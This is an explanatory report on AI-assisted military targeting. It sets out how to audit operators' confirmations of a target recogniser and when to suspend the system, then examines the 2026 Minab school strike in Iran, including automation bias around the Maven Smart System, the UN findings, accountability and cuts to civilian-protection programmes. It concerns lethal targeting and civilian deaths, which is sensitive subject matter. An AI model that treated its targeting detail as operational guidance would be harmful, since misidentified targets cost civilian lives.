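| | False candidates | False candidates caught | Wrong confirmations | Share of confirmations that are wrong |
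|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent recogniser, careful operators | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Weaker recogniser, hurried operators | 200 | 10 | 190 | 19% |
| Poor recogniser, operators who confirm nearly everything | 730 | 7 | 723 | 73% |

The log may contain hints, such as very short viewing times, but investigators can tell these cases apart only by having a sample checked independently. A small sample is enough when the cases differ this much. If checkers pick 60 of the 990 confirmations at random, they should find about 0, 12 or 44 errors, depending on the row.

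The checkers must use evidence that the operator did not have, and they should not know the operator's answer. They should also check the sampled targets before anyone attacks them, because a strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was, and an earlier check can still save the people there. Answers verified this way can safely be used as training labels, unlike unchecked confirmations from operators.

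Some cases will stay unresolved. If the checkers find 42 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 15 they cannot resolve, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 30%, but a unit that drops the unresolved cases will report 7%.

### Warning signs and suspension

Between checks, several patterns in the log should prompt a closer look:

- Viewing times shrink as the queue grows.
- Operators confirm candidates without opening any evidence beyond the first image.
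- Rejections fall after a commander complains about delay.
- Someone dismisses many warnings at once.
- Requests for another look go unanswered, and the operators stop making them.
- Many candidates rest on database entries of the same old date.
- Outsiders report civilian deaths at a place where the log shows no doubts.

Each of these signs may have an innocent explanation. Viewing times may shrink, for example, because a convoy of identical launchers is passing. The unit should find the explanation before it accepts more candidates of the same kind.

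Other events should stop the system without further discussion. Like the rule for slowing down, these conditions have to be in writing before a battle starts. Use should stop when:

- independent checkers find more errors than the agreed limit allows;
- an attack hits a wrong target that an operator had confirmed, and nobody yet knows why;
- a source of data proves wrong or out of date;
- the log stops working;
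- nobody is available to do the independent checks.

The rule must also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. With 3 errors in a sample of 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so the sample can't show whether the system meets a 5% limit. For attacks on ground targets, this doubt should count against using the system, because the people at risk from a wrong guess have no say in the decision.

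A suspension should cover everything that shares the cause of the error. If a new software version mislabels tankers, every unit with that version should stop using it for vehicles. If the fault is in a database, switching off the recogniser achieves little, because analysts will keep choosing targets by hand from the same entries. Use should resume only after someone has found the cause and tested the correction, and an officer outside the unit has agreed. These steps require someone to monitor the system in use, and some officials in the GAO survey could not confirm that anyone was doing so.

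### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

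The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from 2013 showed the two in one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

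There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike on the Minab school in Iran. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) recounts that the investigative group Bellingcat identified an American Tomahawk missile from video and satellite images. According to Lawfare, the US military's initial assessment found that its forces were probably responsible.

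Why it happened is less certain. The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had released no results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had still published nothing by mid-September, so the public explanation comes from unnamed people who spoke mainly to two news organisations.

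Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in or familiar with the inquiry. They said a US analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and entered them in a digital intelligence system that was not linked to the main database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database.

The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming assault at the start of the war left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. They pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff as well.

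CNN had published a different account in July. Three sources told the network that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts that some records needed rechecking, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. According to the summary of CNN's report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. One source called it "obviously old info". Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until later.

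In one account, staff expected a warning that did not come, and in the other, commanders ignored warnings. Both could be true if the alerts gave only a record's age while staff expected Maven to detect that the record contradicted newer information. Better software may supply a missing warning, but if commanders ignored one, someone else needs the power to hold the strike until a person has answered it.

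The pace and the staff cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in 2026, but they cannot explain why the record was wrong, because the fence had been visible for about ten years and the cuts began in 2025. CNN reported that Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The command later refilled a handful of posts.

### Whether AI was to blame

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the Iran campaign. No public evidence shows what Maven did with the school as a target, or that a recogniser ever flagged the building. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

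Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing indicated a fault in its product. Some former officials have blamed people rather than AI. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* points to outdated data and the targeting process, and finds that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part, contrary to early reports.

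On the public evidence, these defenders are right that people, not software, left the record uncorrected and approved the target. But software can contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning. If Bloomberg's account is correct, staff relied on Maven for a check that its maker says was never one of its functions. This is automation bias, because staff trusted the system to do something it may not have been able to do, and accuracy tests of the recogniser would not have revealed that bias.

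### What the UN mission concluded

In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. Centcom denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The experts concluded that the school at Minab was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

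The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports its view that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission found no sign of military use of the school. It also said that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The leaked accounts instead emphasise an old record. If both are right, the inquiry has two failures to explain, since new intelligence about the site should have prompted another check of the building.

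The White House dismissed the council as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The report is not binding. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposely attacked a girls' school, but a charge of recklessness does not require intent to hit children. Amnesty International makes a related argument that relying on outdated intelligence would seriously breach the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

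The reported death tolls differ:

| Reported toll | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 123 children | The Pentagon inquiry as officials described it to Bloomberg, through Hindustan Times |
| More than 150 people, about 120 of them children | The UN mission, through The Straits Times, which attributes the figures to Iranian officials |
| 156 people, 120 of them children | Amnesty International, through Straight Arrow News |
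| 168 people, most of them children | Iranian state media, through Gulf News |
| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media, through Aydogan |
| At least 175 people | Lawfare and the Asser Institute, early in the war |

News organisations have reported the Iranian figure of 168 both as the total killed and as the number of children killed. The other counts of children agree closely, though they may share sources. The conflict research group Airwars says in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it recorded the names and ages of those killed. A list of names lets others check the total, find duplicates and add anyone missing.

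### Several confirmations of one wrong record

If the leaked accounts are right, everyone who consulted the targeting database would have read that the school was military, so another reviewer relying on the same entry would have added no protection. Extra reviewers help only if they check different evidence, just as a second sensor helps only if it does not share the first one's mistake.

Adding a recogniser would not help either. It might correctly detect a building at the listed coordinates, and the operator might correctly confirm that it was there. Their agreement would look like corroboration, although neither step included a check of what the building was used for.

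Later safeguards depend on the same entry. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the school was an unoccupied military facility might have expected few civilian deaths, and so found the attack proportionate on its face. Identification, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review can therefore all rely on one fact, even though they appear to be separate checks.

Confirmation protects civilians only when the operator can consult something that would look different if the record were wrong. Several such checks were possible at Minab:

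| Check | What it might have found | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit on each record, counted from the last observation | A site that nobody had properly observed for years | Commanders waive the limit for hundreds of targets at once |
| A recent image, read by someone who has not seen the record | The wall, the separate entrance and the playground | The reader looks only for military features |
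| A search of every intelligence system for the same place | The analyst's note from 2019 | The systems remain unlinked |
| A comparison with public maps | A school at the coordinates | The map is out of date or omits the school |
| Watching the site before the attack | Children arriving | No aircraft is free, or the school is closed that day |

Palantir reportedly built new checking tools after the strike. A source told Bloomberg that they review the underlying intelligence again, look for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This is a useful addition to software that otherwise speeds targets towards approval, but no public test shows how many errors the tools catch. They could not have found the 2019 note without access to the system that held it, and if they had raised an alert, a commander in a hurry might have set it aside as well.

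A commander can easily dismiss an alert about age alone when much of the target list is old. "Record more than ten years old" could describe hundreds of entries, most of them still correct. An alert such as "New wall and playground since the last observation" would apply to very few entries and give the commander a reason to stop. The system should then block the target until a named person has used new evidence to resolve the conflict.

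Someone also has to correct the database, or the next planner will find the same faulty entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old targeting database and its intended replacement. When Bloomberg asked about flaws in the databases, an agency spokesperson pointed to the analysts' thorough work but did not directly address the flaws, according to The Decoder.

Checking the fixed sites would have taken a modest number of people. If a fresh look took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 250 hours of work. With the breaks assumed earlier, 30 analysts could finish in one 12-hour shift. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and hard cases would take far longer. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so analysts could have done much of this work beforehand. Updating mobile sites first makes sense for finding launchers, which move, but fixed sites also need checking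 because the people inside a building can change completely.

### Who answers for a confirmed error

A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, whatever software they used. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission urged the United States to compensate the victims in full. Deciding which individuals should be held responsible is harder, because an operator, a commander, a database manager and a supplier may each have contributed to the attack.

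The decision record helps investigators separate the operator's responsibility from the commander's. The operator who confirmed the hay truck as a target after viewing it for nine seconds made an error. But if the shift's commander knew that a proper check took 12 minutes and still sent the operator 41 more candidates, the commander bears more of the responsibility. An operator who had an hour and closed a warning without reading it would have much less excuse.

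A dismissed alert is important evidence because it can show that someone knew of a risk. A commander who fears blame may therefore prefer a system that gives fewer warnings, so investigators should ask what the commander could feasibly have found out, as well as what the screen displayed. Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, which Just Security applies to Minab, supports this approach by requiring attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use to presume that it is not.

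Palantir's statement shows why a military must assign responsibility for checking data before it starts using a system. If the supplier does not check the data and the operators believe the software does, nobody is responsible for checking it. The contract and the operators' training should list the checks the software does not perform and name the office that performs them.

After Minab the Pentagon used an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, in which a commander orders fact-finding and recommendations. This can establish who did what, but it may be less suited to judging decisions made above that commander, such as the pace of the opening assault or the cuts in staff. People would be more likely to report near misses to a separate safety inquiry that protected those who reported their own honest mistakes. That protection should not cover anyone who knowingly disregarded a warning.

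Investigators also need to share what they learn before the inquiry ends. If a database entry doesn't reflect what an analyst noted seven years earlier, other entries may be out of date too, and units are still choosing targets from that database. Investigators can warn those units within days without saying who was at fault.

### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had been building a system for this kind of learning. Its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. On 13 May 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported that the department had made progress until early 2025 but had not fully met any objective by the plan's September 2025 deadline.

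In February 2025, senior officials proposed cutting the programme back. By April 2026 the secretary had not announced a decision, but much of the work had stopped. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires the department to operate, had lost leaders and many staff. The Army had stopped funding a data platform that was due to open in October 2025 and would have given every command one standard way to report civilian harm and store the lessons.

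One of the 11 objectives was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive bias. The inspector general found that the Army had reopened a school for red teams, whose members challenge a plan's assumptions, but had then stopped paying for instructors. The inspector general also doubted that the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. Without that standard, a commander may treat as fact what an analyst called "probable".

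The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy replied that the department had appointed the official required by law and that the centre still had full-time staff. He rejected the call for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff also disputed several findings, and the report lists all its recommendations as unresolved.

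Others thought the review was too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026), and Just Security interpreted its findings as showing actual violations of policy and law. The inspector general did not investigate the Minab strike, which happened five months after the review's main work ended in September 2025. The review therefore shows that the safeguards had weakened, but not that stronger ones would have saved the school.

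On the day the report came out, the top US commander for the Iran war said that his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept pointed out that the defunded database could have helped them do so. In July, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. If such an assistant draws on the records that planners used to choose a target, it may repeat their mistake when it assesses the harm.

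Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that all the top commanders Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian protection programme intact. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partially restoring it. In October, Zahn (2026) found in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military had still not accounted for dozens of people killed or injured in 2025. Until it does, nobody can trace those cases to the decisions that caused them.
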